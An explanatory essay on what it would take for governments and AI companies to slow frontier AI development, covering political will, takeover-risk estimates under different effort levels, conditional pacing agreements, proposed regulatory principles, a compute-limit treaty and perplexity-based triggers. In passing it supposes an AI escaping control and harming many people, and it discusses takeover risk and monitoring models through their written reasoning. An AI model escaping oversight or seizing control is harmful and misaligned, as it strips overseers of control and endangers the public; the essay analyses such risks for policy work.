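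Military events seem the least likely to slow AI. Ukraine's army credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, so people who see robots fight may want more of them. Similarly, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 frightened Americans, and within a year Congress passed a law that put large sums into education. The National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled by 1959.

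Preparation also influences what people learn from an event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* recounts that ChatGPT alarmed its writer, who had spent years thinking about what such a system would mean, while others saw the same program and thought only that it was useful. Legislators who had already agreed on what they would do after an accident could act before interest faded, and would be less likely to accept whichever explanation the responsible company offered first.

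The United States would therefore be most likely to slow down if an American company's AI escaped and visibly hurt many Americans. If a Chinese company's AI did the same damage, the technical lesson might be identical, but American officials could just as easily conclude that they had to build a more powerful AI first.

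## What a strong response would require

Political will is how much decision-makers will sacrifice for a measure, and it depends on the measure as well as on the people. A president who would happily fight AI companies over safety tests might refuse to risk a stock-market crash for a pause. Campaigners can succeed either by persuading decision-makers to sacrifice more or by finding a measure that requires less sacrifice.

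In 2026 people who work on AI safety argued about whether the problem was a lack of will or a lack of research. Those who blamed a lack of will pointed to cheap precautions that remained optional. The US government's AI action plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to assemble a dangerous virus, but screening was still not compulsory by mid-2026. By one count, only 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has said that about 40 known precautions, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the danger. He has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time and willingness to take.

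Others put research first. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even a determined government couldn't order companies to use a method that works. Research can also reduce the political will a measure needs. If engineers invent a cheap way to check what a data centre is doing, a treaty may no longer require foreign inspectors at military sites, and more leaders might sign it. Within one country, though, political will looks scarcer than knowledge. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation.

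In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, estimated how much a greater willingness to act would help. The plans describe different levels of effort the world might make to stop AI from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

| Plan | What people are willing to do | Time gained for safety work | Chance of an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
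| A | Governments make a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government makes protecting the American lead a top priority | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months | 20% |
| D | A few dozen employees at most push for precautions | Almost none | 45% |

On these figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C brings the largest improvement, and it needs only one company to change its behaviour. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would be part of that move. But the percentages are one researcher's guesses, and Greenblatt has since said he expects a smaller reduction. A world whose governments can agree on Plan A would probably also be safer in other ways, so the agreement shouldn't be credited with the whole improvement.

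Five conditions would probably make states and companies more willing to slow AI development, or reduce how willing they need to be: decision-makers share a belief in the danger, careful actors don't fall behind, outsiders can check compliance, a trigger for action and a drafted measure are ready, and the losses are shared.

### A shared belief in the danger

Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have no reason to give anything up to prevent it. Most governments find inspections of military sites unacceptable, for example, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks world leaders might allow them if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement kept building, so belief alone isn't enough. Belief also has to spread, and the people with the best evidence work inside companies that have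 reasons to keep that evidence private.

A disclosure scheme in *Who Can Say No?* would bring some of that evidence out. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

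Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that the company has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so.

Before each important decision, the company would record the evidence, who had challenged the decision, who was making it, and whether anyone could still reverse it, and would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The summary would leave out the challengers' names so that junior employees could object safely, but it would name any manager who overrode a warning.

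The company would also publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. If building takes six weeks and checking takes ten, legislators can see the problem without understanding how the model works.

A company could start alone, because the scheme wouldn't require it to reveal technical secrets or slow down. Later, a contract would let the outside supervisor stop a model, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

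The scheme requires little, which is also its weakness. Legislators could read that a company had overridden ten warnings and still do nothing, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Managers who expect the public to read their decisions may also put fewer doubts in writing. Officials who learn how powerful the models are may decide to race to obtain them.

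### Careful companies that don't fall behind

When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their safety policies, both showed that their caution depended on what competitors did. According to Mint, OpenAI now says shared standards are essential so that more cautious companies don't lose ground to competitors.

A conditional commitment can help. Imagine that three equally large companies are considering a six-month slowdown. Each company that slows down loses $10 billion from delayed sales, plus $5 billion from customers who switch to each competitor that carries on. Its slowdown also makes AI safer, which is worth $5 billion to each of the three companies. The table shows what each company gains or loses.

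| Companies that slow down | Result for each that slows down | Result for each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −$15 billion | +$10 billion |
| Two | −$5 billion | +$20 billion |
| All three | +$5 billion | – |

A company is $15 billion better off if it doesn't slow down, whatever the others do. So none of them slows down, although each would gain $5 billion if they all slowed down.

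Now suppose the three companies draw up a contract that binds them only if all three sign. A company that refuses can't profit from the others' restraint, because they won't hold back either. Its choice is between $5 billion and nothing, so it should sign.

A single sceptical company can block the agreement. If the third company values each slowdown at only $2 billion, the agreement gives it $6 billion worth of safety but costs it $10 billion in sales, so it refuses to sign and the contract lapses. The other two could go ahead without it, but each would then lose $5 billion. They would do better to pay the third company $4.5 billion between them to sign, although competition authorities might object.

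In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. No company has announced one. The AI Futures Project warns that such voluntary deals are very fragile, because any frontier company can restart the race by leaving.

A law doesn't need the sceptic's signature. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would bind every American frontier company through five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI set out:

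1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the dangers whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
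3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors have in banks.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work is exempt, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

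The fourth principle matters most if AI research becomes very fast. If a model can help build its successor in 60 days, there could be six new generations a year without a wait, but two or three with a 90-day wait. If each generation took ten days to build, the wait would cut the number from 36 a year to fewer than four. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic's own shorter wait is meant to work like a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

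A company could obey parts of this law only on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate one as its real policy.

The larger difficulty is that an American law can't bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would take about a year to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates around six months. On either estimate, a national law can gain some time, and the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Slowing down for several years would require an agreement with China.

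### Compliance that outsiders can check

In the three-company example, a company that signed the contract but secretly carried on would make $20 billion instead of $5 billion. If it had a 50% chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $30 billion would deter it. Better detection would reduce the penalty needed, to about $17 billion if the chance of getting caught were 90%.

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and the later START treaties included similar inspections. But an AI model is a file, which is easier to hide and copy than a missile.

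Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore designed their treaty around the chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. The treaty would divide training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
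| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model when it came out in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. The main duties in California's safety law apply only to models that take a hundred times the limit.

To enforce the limits, governments would first find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take roughly two to four years to carry out 10^24 operations, so someone with a small hidden cluster couldn't easily train a forbidden model.

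Inspectors would then check that companies used the monitored chips to run existing models, not to train new ones. The treaty would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring. Without this rule, better training methods would let companies build dangerous models within the limits. Countries that refused to join might face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

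Research would be much harder to inspect than chips. A scientist can work on a better training method with only a notebook, and a government that won't admit foreigners to its military data centres probably won't admit them to its secret laboratories. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. But watching researchers would no longer reveal a secret programme if AI could do the research.

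Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has other drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, harming industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets. It could also create opportunities for authoritarian rule. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

Checking compliance with a domestic law would be easier, because a government can send auditors into its own companies and punish those who lie to them. The auditors could still be too lenient. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative framework would require companies to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

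### A trigger and a drafted measure

Stock exchanges stop trading when share prices fall by an amount fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the exchanges wrote this rule in calm times so that nobody has to decide in a panic. AI development has no equivalent rule, and public interest fades quickly after an accident.

The log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 could serve as a trigger. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to track how well their models do this:

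log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its scores correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the model that began solving mathematics problems that had long been open.

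Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, companies would not cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a stated safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. They would then set the next limit and milestone. A rule like this would account for improvements in training methods, which a cap on computing power would not.

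Differences in how companies divide text into tokens can badly distort the comparison. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, but the first company divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300. If the first model scores 0.76, the second scores about 0.58 and appears to have passed the danger zone.

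*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* partly solves this problem by adjusting scores to a common number of tokens, which would raise the second model's score to 0.76 as well. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had used in training.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that a model with a lower score isn't always more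 accurate.

Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, which is presumably why he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the idea.

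Amodei's plan has the same gap. He would let a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, but suggests no values for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier OpenAI proposal for describing how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the measuring. The companies have proposed many of the powers a regulator might need, but haven't said at what point it should use them.

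### Sharing the losses

If a measure would ruin a few companies or regions, they will resist it fiercely, even if the country as a whole would benefit. The Montreal Protocol eased the burden on poorer countries, and DuPont could live with it. A slowdown in AI would last longer if companies could keep earning money and their customers could keep the tools they already use.

The AI Futures Project's plan for pacing within the United States attempts this, in stages:

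1. The government could begin with a temporary pause on all training.
2. It would then replace the pause with the 70% minimum for outside customers and a minimum for safety research. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% later, so that little would go wrong if companies misused it at first.
3. Auditors inside the companies would check where the compute went. Companies could not train on their customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI, since either would let them continue their research through somebody else.
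4. The government would measure the models' abilities and raise or lower the minimums. It could instead forbid companies to use recent models for AI research.
5. Once independent assessors were good enough, it would set a maximum level of risk for each company.

Holding every frontier company to the same percentages would favour those that already have many customers over those still mostly doing research. If at least 70% of the chips in use had to serve customers, a company with 100,000 chips and enough customers to occupy 70,000 of them could use them all and would lose no sales. If its customers needed only 40,000, it could use no more than about 57,000 and would have to leave the other 43,000 idle or rent them out.

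The final stage shares the losses less predictably. An official can't easily use a fixed percentage of compute to punish a company the president dislikes, but could pressure an assessor to call its models dangerous. Even with honest assessors, three companies each at the proposed limit of roughly 1% risk a month would together reach a 40% chance of a takeover in about 17 months, if their risks were independent.

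The plan doesn't compensate shareholders, pension savers or the lenders who financed data centres. Compensating them might win support for a slowdown, but it would also reward people for betting that nobody would slow AI down, and could encourage companies to build more in the hope of a larger payment. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggests studying could compensate people who didn't choose the risk, by paying for worker retraining or cheaper electricity near data centres.

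### Whether a pause would be worth having

Even if all five conditions held, some people would not want a pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can make it safe. Mowshowitz replies that the fear of authoritarian states is a reason to oppose only a pause that excludes China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The benefits Amodei expects from AI would still be a reason to oppose such a pause.

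Amodei's father died of a disease that Amodei says became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it will cause more such deaths. On Jones's assumptions about how many lives AI could save, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by roughly half a percentage point, so a ten-year delay would need to cut it by about five points.

Greenblatt guesses that the risk of AI takeover is 38 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D. Not every takeover would kill everyone, and he has since lowered his estimate, but it would have to fall a long way before the delay caused more deaths than it prevented. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% would reach the opposite conclusion, because even a perfect pause could remove only two points.

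A pause could also come at the wrong time. Safety researchers may learn more from an extra year with highly capable models, which could help with their work, than from an extra year with today's models. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down most when AI is close to automating AI research. Some of its members think aggressive pacing would clearly help already, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. They all favour starting with moderate limits, partly because a government that waits for the ideal moment might change its mind or fail to notice it.

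A long pause might also end with AI advancing faster than it would have without one. Companies could keep buying chips to serve their customers, and if the agreement collapsed, they could switch all those chips to research at once. A treaty could reduce this danger by limiting chip production as well as use, but that would make the treaty more expensive. These are stronger arguments against a long pause without preparation than against the waits and thresholds Amodei proposes.

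### The cost of waiting

Waiting for AI to become more frightening may increase political will, but it may also make restraint more expensive. Suppose leaders would accept a loss of up to $100 billion for a treaty that would cost them $200 billion. If the amount they would accept doubles every two years but the cost doubles every year, then in two years they would accept a loss of $200 billion, but the treaty would cost $800 billion.

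Better training methods are probably the clearest example Barnett gives of how a treaty limit on training compute could become ineffective. He cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and at the fastest rate in about 13 months. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations would then no longer prevent anyone from building it. Governments could lower the limit, but they would have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

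The table gives some of the changes Barnett describes and his view of whether governments could reverse them.

| Change | Why restraint becomes harder | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods improve | Small, hidden clusters become sufficient | Almost impossible |
| A company trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy | Almost impossible |
| Chips spread to more owners and countries | Inspectors can't find them all | Difficult |
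| Businesses and the public come to depend on AI | Voters and companies resist limits | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against limits | Yes |

The second change would have the most drastic consequences. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Governments need to watch only large data centres until such a model exists, but afterwards they may also have to watch every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

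Barnett helped write the draft treaty, so he has a stake in showing that governments should act soon. He concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so his warning is hard to disprove. Someone could have made it in 2023 and could make it again in 2030. Some of the trends could also reverse. If AI puts many people out of work, voters might become more willing to restrict it, and better monitoring could make a treaty cheaper to enforce.

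His immediate recommendations don't depend on knowing the date. Governments would record where the chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. They would also fund research on how to tell training from inference, make companies report their models' abilities, and start exchanging information with rival countries.

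These steps would let AI development continue, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little. He also wants to use export controls to stop more countries from learning to make advanced chips. That could backfire, because China already sees American controls as an attempt to hold it back, and no treaty would work without China. Tracking chips would be worthwhile even for a government that opposes a pause today, since it may change its mind later, when the chips are harder to find.
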